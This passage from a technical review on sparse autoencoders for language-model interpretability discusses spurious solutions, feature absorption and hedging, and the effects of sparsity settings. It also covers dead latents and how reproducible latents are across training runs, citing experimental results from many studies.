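$$\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}(w_2 + w_3) = -(v_2 + v_3) = v_1$$

The same happens for the other two features. The loss is zero, but no latent comes within 60 degrees of any feature. Someone interpreting this SAE would find one latent for "feature 2 or 3", one for "feature 1 or 3" and one for "feature 1 or 2".

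This false solution uses two latents where the true one uses one, so limiting active latents can help. With unit-length decoder directions, an L1 penalty on the latents would be twice as large for the reversed triangle. TopK with $K = 1$ rules out this solution, because a single active latent can reproduce a feature exactly only if its decoder direction is parallel to that feature. But $K = 2$ allows the reversed triangle, and SAEs for language models use a much larger $K$.

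### What zero loss requires

Tang and colleagues, who don't require shared weights, replace the true loss $L$ with a simpler one that counts only activations containing a single feature:

$$\tilde L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i\,\big\|v_i - W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}} v_i)\big\|^2$$

The weight $M_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is active alone, multiplied by the average square of its value when active. For features that activate independently with probability $1-S$, where $1-S$ is at most $1/n$, they prove that

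$$|L - \tilde L| \;\le\; n^2 (1-S)^2\, C$$

where $C$ is the largest squared reconstruction error on any activation.

Since $n(1-S)$ is the average number of active features, the bound is $C$ times the square of that average. With an average of 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 1% of $C$. With an average of 1, the limit of what the theorem allows, they may differ by as much as $C$. The bound is then uninformative, because neither loss can exceed $C$ by much. With 80 active features, the same formula would give $6400\,C$. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may degrade at realistic sparsity, and even their own synthetic benchmark has 10 active features on average. Their results about $\tilde L$ therefore apply to a setting in which features are rarely active together. This limits how well the theorems explain real SAEs, but it also means that the problems Tang and colleagues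 identify arise even in a very favourable setting.

The simplified loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every feature on its own. This condition does not restrict which latents produce the reconstruction. The reversed triangle satisfies it, and Tang and colleagues' own solutions that match no true feature satisfy it at least approximately. They attribute the ambiguity to having more latents than features, but the reversed triangle shows that it can also occur when the numbers are equal. To address it, they propose feature anchoring, which ties some latents to directions already known to be meaningful.

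### Where training can get stuck

As long as each feature keeps activating the same latents, the simplified loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. Tang and colleagues call this piecewise biconvexity. The encoder and decoder are each easy to optimise separately, but optimising them together can still get stuck at a partial minimum, where changing either one alone cannot lower the loss.

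Their earlier example is such a point. In it, one latent represents two perpendicular features and the other is dead. The features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the activation function keeps only the largest positive latent. The first latent has encoder weights $(1,1)$ and decoder direction $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the second latent's encoder and decoder entries are all zero. The squared error is $\tfrac12$ for each feature, so with both weights $M_i$ equal to 1, the loss is 1.

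It may seem that a better direction for the first latent would lower this loss, but none exists. Put the two reconstructions side by side as the columns of a matrix. A perfect SAE would produce the identity matrix. A single latent can only produce multiples of its one decoder direction, so its matrix has rank one. If that direction is the unit vector $(a, b)$, the best multiple leaves an error of $1 - a^2$ on the first feature and $1 - b^2$ on the second. The total is

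$$(1 - a^2) + (1 - b^2) = 2 - (a^2 + b^2) = 1$$

whatever the direction. The latent could turn all the way to the first feature and reconstruct it perfectly, but it would then miss the second feature entirely, and the loss would still be 1.

Only the second latent can lower the loss, but it is dead, meaning that it never activates, so it receives no gradient. A small change to its weights wouldn't help either, because the first latent would still have the larger value and the activation function keeps only the larger one. The change must be large enough for the second latent to have the larger value on one of the features. For instance, encoder weights $(0, 2)$ and decoder direction $(0, \tfrac12)$ make it reconstruct the second feature exactly. The loss drops to $\tfrac12$, and training can then turn the first latent towards the first feature until the loss is zero. Practitioners try to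 make such large changes by resampling dead latents, which means giving them new weights during training.

Tang and colleagues state a much more general theorem. It covers every division of the features among the latents that some encoder can produce and in which at least one latent is assigned several features. They claim that each such division has a partial minimum with positive loss. If there are at least as many latents as features, such a division always leaves some latent without a feature, so all of these minima involve dead latents. The theorem doesn't explain latents that mix features in an SAE with no dead latents.

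The general claim is also too strong, because it fails for the same two features when one is more common. Suppose the weights are $M_1 = 2$ and $M_2 = 1$. A latent pointing halfway between the features now has a loss of 1.5, while one pointing along the first feature has a loss of 1. No shared latent is stationary, and training turns it towards the more common feature. The proof reaches the wrong conclusion because of an algebraic error in the encoder's gradient, where each feature direction is replaced with a single number. Training can still get trapped, but with the first latent representing the more common feature perfectly and the second staying dead, so the SAE never learns the rarer feature.

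### Nested concepts and feature absorption

In the cases so far, where features rarely occur together, the true features at least tie for the lowest loss. But when one concept implies another, other features can have a lower loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified the resulting failure and named it feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent has taken over.

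Their example is the word "short", which always starts with S. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors representing "starts with S" and "short". If the latents match these true features, the word "short" activates both. The SAE can activate only one by giving the second latent the decoder direction $v_1 + v_2$, which already includes "starts with S". The first latent must then stay off for "short", which it does if its encoder weights are $v_1 - v_2$. With these weights, it still receives 1 on other S-words but receives $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short".

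Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the sparsity penalty decides. Suppose that 20% of tokens are other S-words and 5% are "short". The average total activation is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$$

for the true features, and

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.25$$

with absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the SAE moves from the first solution to the second, whenever the two features ever occur together. Many training recipes require decoder directions to have length 1, which reduces the saving because the second latent must then take the value $\sqrt2$ on "short". The average is about 0.27, still below 0.30. Tang and colleagues prove a weaker result, that an encoder with an absorption pattern exists whenever a general concept divides into specific ones. Their theorem shows that absorption is possible, while the penalty argument shows why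 training would favour it.

The usual test of recovery, which measures the cosine similarity between decoder directions and true features, can miss one of the two errors here. The first latent's decoder direction still matches "starts with S" perfectly, so the test would count that feature as found, even though the encoder no longer detects every case of it. The second latent's decoder direction is 45 degrees away from "short", so it would fail a strict test.

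Absorption also occurs in less tidy settings. In one of Chanin and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the strength of the general feature varied a little. When the specific latent was active, the general latent activated at only 0.22 if the general feature's true value was 1, and switched off if that value fell to 0.75. In another experiment, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent still dropped to 0.67 when both features were present. The researchers call these cases partial absorption.

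They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for the Gemma 2 models. One SAE with about 16,000 latents has a latent that tracks words starting with S fairly well. It scores 0.81 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The latent doesn't activate on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. To check whether this second latent carries the spelling information, the team removed it and measured how much less the model favoured the correct first letter. Removing it had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first took the "starts with S" direction out of the latent, so the latent for "short" was carrying the spelling information.

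To measure how often this happens, they trained linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to labelled activations) to detect each first letter. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the letter's own latents missed, and counted a case as absorption if one other latent clearly carried the information. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. Every SAE they tested had some absorption, including SAEs for Llama and Qwen models and ones trained with TopK. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and lower in SAEs that allowed more latents to be active. Their count leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature, so the true rates are probably higher. These tests cover only spelling, so they don't show how common absorption is for more abstract concepts.

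### Too few latents and feature hedging

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but narrow SAEs have the opposite problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls feature hedging. If an SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features, the loss is lowest when that latent also includes part of the missing feature. This comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

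One of their examples has a general feature $v_1$ and a specific feature $v_2$ in perpendicular directions, but only one latent. The general feature appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with the specific one on 10%. Let the encoder and decoder share one unit vector, tilted by an angle $\theta$ from $v_1$ towards $v_2$. The expected reconstruction error is

$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

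With no tilt, the latent is exactly the general feature and the error is 0.100. A small tilt hardly changes the error on inputs with the general feature alone, because $\sin^2\theta$ is flat near $\theta = 0$, but it immediately lowers the error on inputs with both features. Some tilt is therefore better than none at any nonzero rate of co-occurrence. Here the error is lowest, at 0.070, with a tilt of about 17 degrees. If the percentages are swapped, so that the features usually appear together, the best tilt is about 40 degrees and the error falls from 0.300 to 0.046.

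A sparsity penalty can't remove this mixture. The specific feature never appears without the general one, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent activate more often. The penalty can help when features are merely correlated. In an experiment where the second feature had a 20% chance of appearing with the first and a 10% chance without it, hedging occurred with a weak penalty but not with a strong one. When the features were anti-correlated, meaning they tended not to appear together, the latent acquired a *negative* component of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the correlated and anti-correlated cases. For nested features, however, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

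Nobody knows which features an SAE trained on a language model is missing, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unenlarged copy on the same tokens. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new latents represent. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, they tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, and the measure was above zero at every width and much higher at 4,096 latents and below.

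The random directions are a rather weak control. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any incidental drift in the old ones probably lie disproportionately along those directions. Some of the measured shift may therefore not be hedging. In a more convincing case study, the team added a single latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use. The attribute can refer to several things besides style sheets, so a general latent seems to have lost a specific feature it had partly contained.

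Hedging and absorption push the encoder of a general latent in opposite directions, so they might be made to cancel. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, train nested groups of latents that must each reconstruct the activation without the latents outside the group. This discourages absorption, because a specific latent outside the smallest group can't fill in for a general latent inside it. But the smallest group is a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues adjusted how much the inner groups count in the loss. In a synthetic example with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 recovered the true features almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2B, intermediate weights beat both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks. When the three specific features had different frequencies, however, no single weight worked for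 all three. The general latent still contained part of the most common specific feature and still switched off partly for the rarest. The right weights depend on how often each feature occurs, which is unknown for a real model.

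## Why do the results depend so much on the training settings?

Every SAE training setting is partly a guess about the data: how many features there are, how many are active on a token, or how strong a feature must be to count as present. Nobody knows these facts for a real language model. A wrong guess changes which directions the SAE learns and sometimes lowers the reconstruction error, so researchers can't rely on the training loss to detect it.

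### Penalties and thresholds

Take one latent with a unit-length decoder direction, and suppose that its feature is present with strength $x$. If no other latent is involved, the best value $z \ge 0$ for an L1 SAE minimises

$$\tfrac12 (x - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The derivative is $z - x + \lambda$, so the best value is $z = x - \lambda$ when $x$ is above $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. (The shrinkage was $\lambda/2$ in the earlier example because that loss used the full squared error instead of half of it.) With $\lambda = 0.5$, a feature of strength 4 shrinks by an eighth to 3.5, one of strength 1 shrinks by half to 0.5, and one of strength 0.4 becomes 0.

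$\lambda$ sets both the strength below which a signal counts as interference and the amount subtracted from every stronger signal. The right cutoff depends on the unknown amount of interference that overlapping features cause, and raising $\lambda$ to remove more of it also distorts the true values more. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that L1 SAEs on the small model Pythia 70M lost up to about 25% of latent strength when 22 latents were active on average.

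*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE to separate the two jobs. Its loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever the latent's value. In the one-latent case, keeping the feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds $x^2$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5, and the same three features get the values 4, 1 and 0.

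The difficulty is learning the threshold. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 affects only inputs on which the latent's value before thresholding lies between those two numbers. For almost any single input, the gradient is therefore zero. Averaged over all inputs, however, the loss changes smoothly with the threshold $\theta$, at the rate

$$(\bar I - \lambda)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the density of inputs at the threshold, and $\bar I$ is the average squared error that the latent removes on those inputs. If $\bar I$ is less than the penalty $\lambda$ for activating the latent, the threshold should rise.

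Training estimates this rate from inputs in a small window around the threshold. The window's width, called the bandwidth, is another setting. If the density is 0.5, a batch of 4,000 tokens puts about 2 inputs in a window of width 0.001 and about 200 in a window of width 0.1. The narrow window gives a noisy estimate, while the wide one gives a biased estimate because many of its inputs are not at the threshold. The best bandwidth therefore depends on how many inputs fall near each latent's threshold, which differs between latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found by trial that 0.001 worked well across models and layers, after rescaling activations to a mean square of 1. He and colleagues used 0.001 for every SAE in their Qwen3 collection.

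### How many latents should be active?

Choosing $K$ for a TopK SAE means assuming that every token has the same number of active features. With $K = 50$, a token with 10 features leaves up to 40 latents free to fit interference, while a token with 120 features loses at least 70. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead of to each token. For 4,000 tokens and $K = 50$, it keeps the 200,000 largest latent values, so a complicated token can use more than 50. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces the fixed limit with sparsemax, a function that lets the number of active latents vary with the input. Most researchers still choose an average number of active latents, and Chen and colleagues compared their own method with TopK at $K = 20$, 30 and 50 on synthetic data.

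*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests what happens when the average L0 is set incorrectly. Its smallest synthetic dataset has five perpendicular features, with two active on average. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an average L0 of 2 learned all five features. When training started from this correct solution but with L0 set to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative too. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

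A larger dataset had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. These mixtures reconstructed the data better than the true dictionary did at the same L0, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared to 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, so here they would have rejected the correct SAE.

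The cause resembles feature hedging, except that there are too few active latents rather than too few latents overall. If two features sometimes occur together but only one latent may be active, tilting that latent towards the other feature by a small enough amount removes more error than it adds, as in the earlier hedging example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum.

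The proof that features mix requires only that they sometimes occur together, but uncorrelated features did not mix in the experiments. This may be because the SAE in the proof has no bias terms. A bias can supply the average contribution of the features that the budget leaves out.

The starting L0 matters as well. An SAE that began with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 still found the right features, but one that began at 2 and moved to 11 kept many wrong ones. If the true L0 is unknown, it is therefore safer to start too high than too low.

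The researchers looked for the right L0 without ground truth by averaging the absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. This average should rise when latents mix features, because the mixtures share components. In the synthetic data, it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect labelled concepts from only a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that their latents are mixtures. This evidence is indirect, because good probing performance doesn't establish how many features are active. On one Gemma layer, the average cosine was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so it was better at ruling out very low values than at picking the best one.

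There may be no single best L0. On Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others seemed worse, as if the same L0 were too low for some and too high for others. The best L0 also depends on the width of the SAE. For an SAE with 25 latents trained on the 50-feature data, it was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that were active at once.

### Rare latents and paraphrases

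Raising $K$ can also reduce sensitivity, which is how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this at layer 8 of GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looking separately at rare latents, those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs. People usually raise the number of latents and $K$ together. Going from 3,072 latents with $K = 32$ to 12,288 with $K = 128$ reduced the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.650 to 0.585. For latents active on at least half of inputs, it fell only from 0.998 to 0.956.

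To separate the effects of width and $K$, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $K$. Averaged over the widths, rare-latent sensitivity was 0.645 at $K = 32$, 0.591 at $K = 64$ and 0.497 at $K = 128$. Averaged over $K$, it hardly changed with width. However, the widest SAEs scored 0.585 at $K = 128$ in the main experiment, far above the 0.497 average for that $K$ and slightly above the 0.570 average for that width. Most of the decline with $K$ must therefore come from the narrower SAEs, and $K$ may matter little at the largest width.

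The proposed cause is that latents near the cutoff have very similar scores. With a larger $K$, the last latent selected often scores almost the same as the next one down, so a small change in wording can swap them. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, just inside the budget, fell to 155th on a paraphrase. Across all cases, 94% of the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

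Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff quadrupled the reconstruction error and reduced sensitivity. A more targeted repair adds a loss term whenever a latent that is active on the original text does not score clearly higher on the paraphrase than the latents just below the cutoff. On 856 texts not used to design the repair, it raised rare-latent sensitivity by 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction. The gain was only 1.7 points on a Qwen model and zero on Gemma-2-9B.

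The repair trains the SAE on pairs like those in the test, and both the repair and the test use activations averaged over a whole text, so the repair may not make latents steadier on individual tokens. Some rare latents may also represent wording, and those should switch off when the wording changes. Still, the result complicates the advice to raise L0, because a higher L0 may give cleaner directions but make it less certain which weak latents are active. Neither study measured both effects.

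### Width and feature splitting

The number of latents stands in for the number of features. If there are too few latents, hedging occurs. If there are many, feature splitting may occur, in which several latents for more specific concepts replace a general latent found in a narrower SAE. In absorption, by contrast, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs where its concept is present.

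Suppose all mentions of weekdays share a component of length 1, and each day adds its own perpendicular component of length 0.3. A single "weekday" latent leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each mention. Seven latents, one per day, leave no error, and only one is active at a time. A wider SAE can therefore lower its error without raising L0, but it then has no latent for weekdays in general. The loss doesn't show whether the model itself uses one weekday feature or seven.

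On Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues replaced attention outputs with their SAEs' reconstructions and checked how well the model still predicted text. The results were less consistent across layers with about 65,000 latents than with 16,000. He and colleagues tentatively attribute this to splitting and absorption. But they used the same training settings for both widths, so the settings may have suited the smaller SAE better. Dead latents are another possible explanation.

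### Why latents die

Many latents are dead before training starts, as Simon, Adams and Zou show in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Let $\mu$ be the mean activation. Before the nonlinearity, a latent with encoder weights $w$ and no bias receives

$$w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. If it is very negative, no input can make the latent active, and if it is very positive, the latent is active on every input. In a TopK SAE, a latent that is always active also takes one of the k active slots from other latents.

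Simon and colleagues summarise the problem with a ratio $\gamma$, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Across randomly initialised latents, the constant term varies about $\gamma$ times as much as a typical latent's response varies across inputs. In 100,000 inputs, the largest response is about 4.26 standard deviations above average, so the fraction of latents that ReLU keeps at zero on every input is

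$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.001% for $\gamma = 1$, 20% for $\gamma = 5$, and nearly 50% for very large $\gamma$. TopK adds a second way to die, since the same $K$ latents may have the largest values every time. With 8,192 latents and $K = 64$, the corresponding formula gives 98% at $\gamma = 15$. Simon and colleagues measured 98% on AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model with about that ratio. GPT-2 has a ratio below 1 and almost no dead latents.

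There are several repairs, and they suit different causes:

| Repair | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Periodically gives dead latents new weights, aimed at poorly reconstructed inputs | Acts only after latents have died |
| Auxiliary loss | Trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others | In its usual TopK form, gives no gradient to latents that ReLU holds at zero |
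| Mean-centring | Starts the SAE's bias at the mean activation | Not enough by itself if activations vary in only a few directions |
| Whitening | Rescales activations to vary equally in all directions | Changes the data that the SAE learns from |
| Subspace initialisation | Starts latents in the directions where activations vary most | Less certain to work in extreme cases |

On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training. The auxiliary loss reduced this to about 25%, and mean-centring to nearly zero. Training can learn the mean without centring, but only slowly. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, the bias was still about 10% short of the mean after two million steps. Dead latents also reduced the quality of the others. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, the average cosine between the true features and their best-matching latents was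 0.97 with mean-centring and 0.38 without it.

Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on the language models they tried. They worked mainly with the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Dead latents are harder to avoid in SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that these outputs effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream, and that SAEs had more dead latents where this figure was lower. Combining subspace initialisation with an optimiser designed for sparse gradients reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents on Llama-3.1-8B.

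Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on how many tokens are checked. Wang and colleagues count a latent as dead if it never activates on 10 million tokens. A feature that occurs once in 20 million tokens on average has a 61% chance of not appearing in that sample, so a perfect latent for it would probably count as dead. In the synthetic benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026), dead latents became more common at low L0 despite an auxiliary loss, but many of them activated occasionally. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created the benchmark, interpret this as a sign of poor local minima.

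### Feature starvation

Chaudhry and colleagues explain dead latents differently, through what they call feature starvation. They argue that L1 sparse coding itself is unstable when decoder directions overlap strongly. For two directions with a cosine of 0.99, a change of 0.01 in the activation can change the exact code by 0.1. A one-layer encoder can follow such rapid changes only with very large weights. Training instead pushes the affected latents below zero, they argue, and the latents stay there because of the ReLU.

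The adaptive elastic net modifies the L1 loss in two ways. It adds a penalty $\lambda_2\|z\|^2$ on squared latent values, which stops the ideal code from changing too fast. For a fixed dictionary and fixed penalty weights, the code provably changes by at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times the change in the activation. It also gives each latent its own L1 weight, which is lower for latents that have been active a lot and higher for those that have not. This reduces shrinkage for established latents but makes it harder for a latent to learn a rare feature.

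The theory guarantees less than it seems to. With $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, the value used on Llama 3.1 8B, the bound allows the code to change by about 35 times as much as the activation, so a change of 0.01 in the activation could still change the code by 0.35. A further theorem shows that the method identifies which latents are truly in use, if the running averages of latent activity converge to the correct values. This theorem also takes the dictionary as given, so it does not guarantee that training finds the right directions.

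In the experiments, the main comparison was with TopK SAEs trained without an auxiliary loss, although practitioners normally use one:

| Model | Approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
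| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The new method usually had far fewer dead latents, but it always explained less of the variance, and much less on Llama. Chaudhry and colleagues regard this as a different trade-off and leave human tests of interpretability to future work.

Their most dramatic result may have a simpler cause, a large mean in the activations. On synthetic data whose 1,024 feature directions all shared a large common component, TopK left 97.7% of latents dead at $K = 16$ and 96.5% at $K = 32$. These figures are close to the 98.4% and 96.9% that would result if the same $K$ latents were active on every input. Simon and colleagues predict this pattern when activations have a large mean, which a shared component produces if the codes are non-negative. If so, mean-centring might have prevented most of these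 deaths without any change to the penalty.

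## Why do two runs on the same data learn different latents?

An SAE starts training from random weights, so two runs with identical settings and data can learn different latents. Published estimates of the share of latents that reappear in a second run range from under 2% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count a match and how long they train. The latents that don't reappear usually contribute little to reconstruction, which suggests that several versions of them would give nearly the same training loss.

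### How many latents do two runs share?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

Latents have no natural order, so the researchers had to pair them up before comparing them. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

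Comparing a run against more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest match in another run activated on short fragments inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

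Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, matched the latents one-to-one between runs, and found an average decoder cosine of 0.80. They had chosen the settings that gave the highest agreement, so this is closer to a best case than a typical one. The average also doesn't show how many latents matched well. In these SAEs, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, though this is a looser cutoff than 0.7.

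The two groups also disagree about whether L1 or TopK SAEs share more latents across runs. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 SAEs on GPT-2 shared more, even at similar sparsity, and they cite earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs in which over 90% of latents were shared. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed more. Many latents in their L1 SAE activated very rarely and matched poorly, which lowered the average. The ranking may therefore depend on how well the L1 SAE was trained and how heavily the comparison weights its rarest latents.

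### Why the published figures differ

Two latents with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so they may still differ noticeably. But the match is very unlikely to be chance, because two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04. A stricter threshold lowers the share of latents that count as matched.

The share of latents that match between two runs depends little on whether several latents may match the same partner, but it can be much lower if the encoders must match as well as the decoders. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's stricter test, which also requires the encoders to match.

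The number of runs matters too. A latent with a 75% chance of reappearing in any other run has a 56% chance of reappearing in both of two other runs, but only a 10% chance of reappearing in all of eight. The table also includes *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), which use different numbers of runs. All the SAEs in the table are TopK SAEs.

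| Study | Model | Latents | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine between runs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |
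| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder match across three runs | under 2% |

The last two rows concern the same layer of the same model. The matching rule can't explain the gap between them, because fewer than 10% of latents matched even when Jedryszek and Crook compared decoders alone, so the cause must lie in the training. Lim and colleagues used half as many latents and trained on 1 billion tokens in a fixed order.

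Jedryszek and Crook raised the share of live latents common to their own runs to about 35% by penalizing large weights. With $K = 40$, the penalty left only about 1,700 of the 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage did, from at most 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

Longer training increases agreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on small amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, the fraction of latents shared with the 500-million-token SAE was 2% after training on 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the fully trained SAE's much earlier, so a good reconstruction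 score is weak evidence that the latents have settled.

Even at 5 million tokens, matching latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents. But partners can have different meanings. In one pair from an L1 SAE, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

Layer and width also matter, though not in a consistent direction. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the share of latents that almost never reappear. Quadrupling the width reduced that share from 22% to 9% on layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to how stable another SAE will be, though *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) quotes it without giving the model or width behind it.

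### Ninety-six runs of one SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $K = 64$. All saw the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. After 10 billion training tokens, about 8% were still unstable, and that share had nearly stopped falling.

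Raising $K$ from 32 to 80 improved reconstruction but reduced stability. Explained variance rose from 0.862 to 0.902, while the share of unstable latents rose from 5% to 12%. Lim and colleagues saw a much sharper drop in stability on Pythia-70M, where only 3% of latents were stable at $K = 256$. Most latents in that SAE were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable.

L1 SAEs were far more stable than TopK SAEs, which supports Paulo and Belrose. With 62 latents active on average, 81% of an L1 SAE's latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but its explained variance was 0.833. Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully account for the difference in stability. An L1 SAE with an explained variance of 0.856 had 0.6% unstable latents, compared with 5% for a TopK SAE at 0.862. But the L1 SAE used 91 active latents to reach that level, while the TopK SAE used only 32.

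To test whether unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of latents and measured the effect on explained variance and on the model's next-word predictions. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers more than compensated by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still changed explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on predictions. Removing the stable latents harmed both much more.

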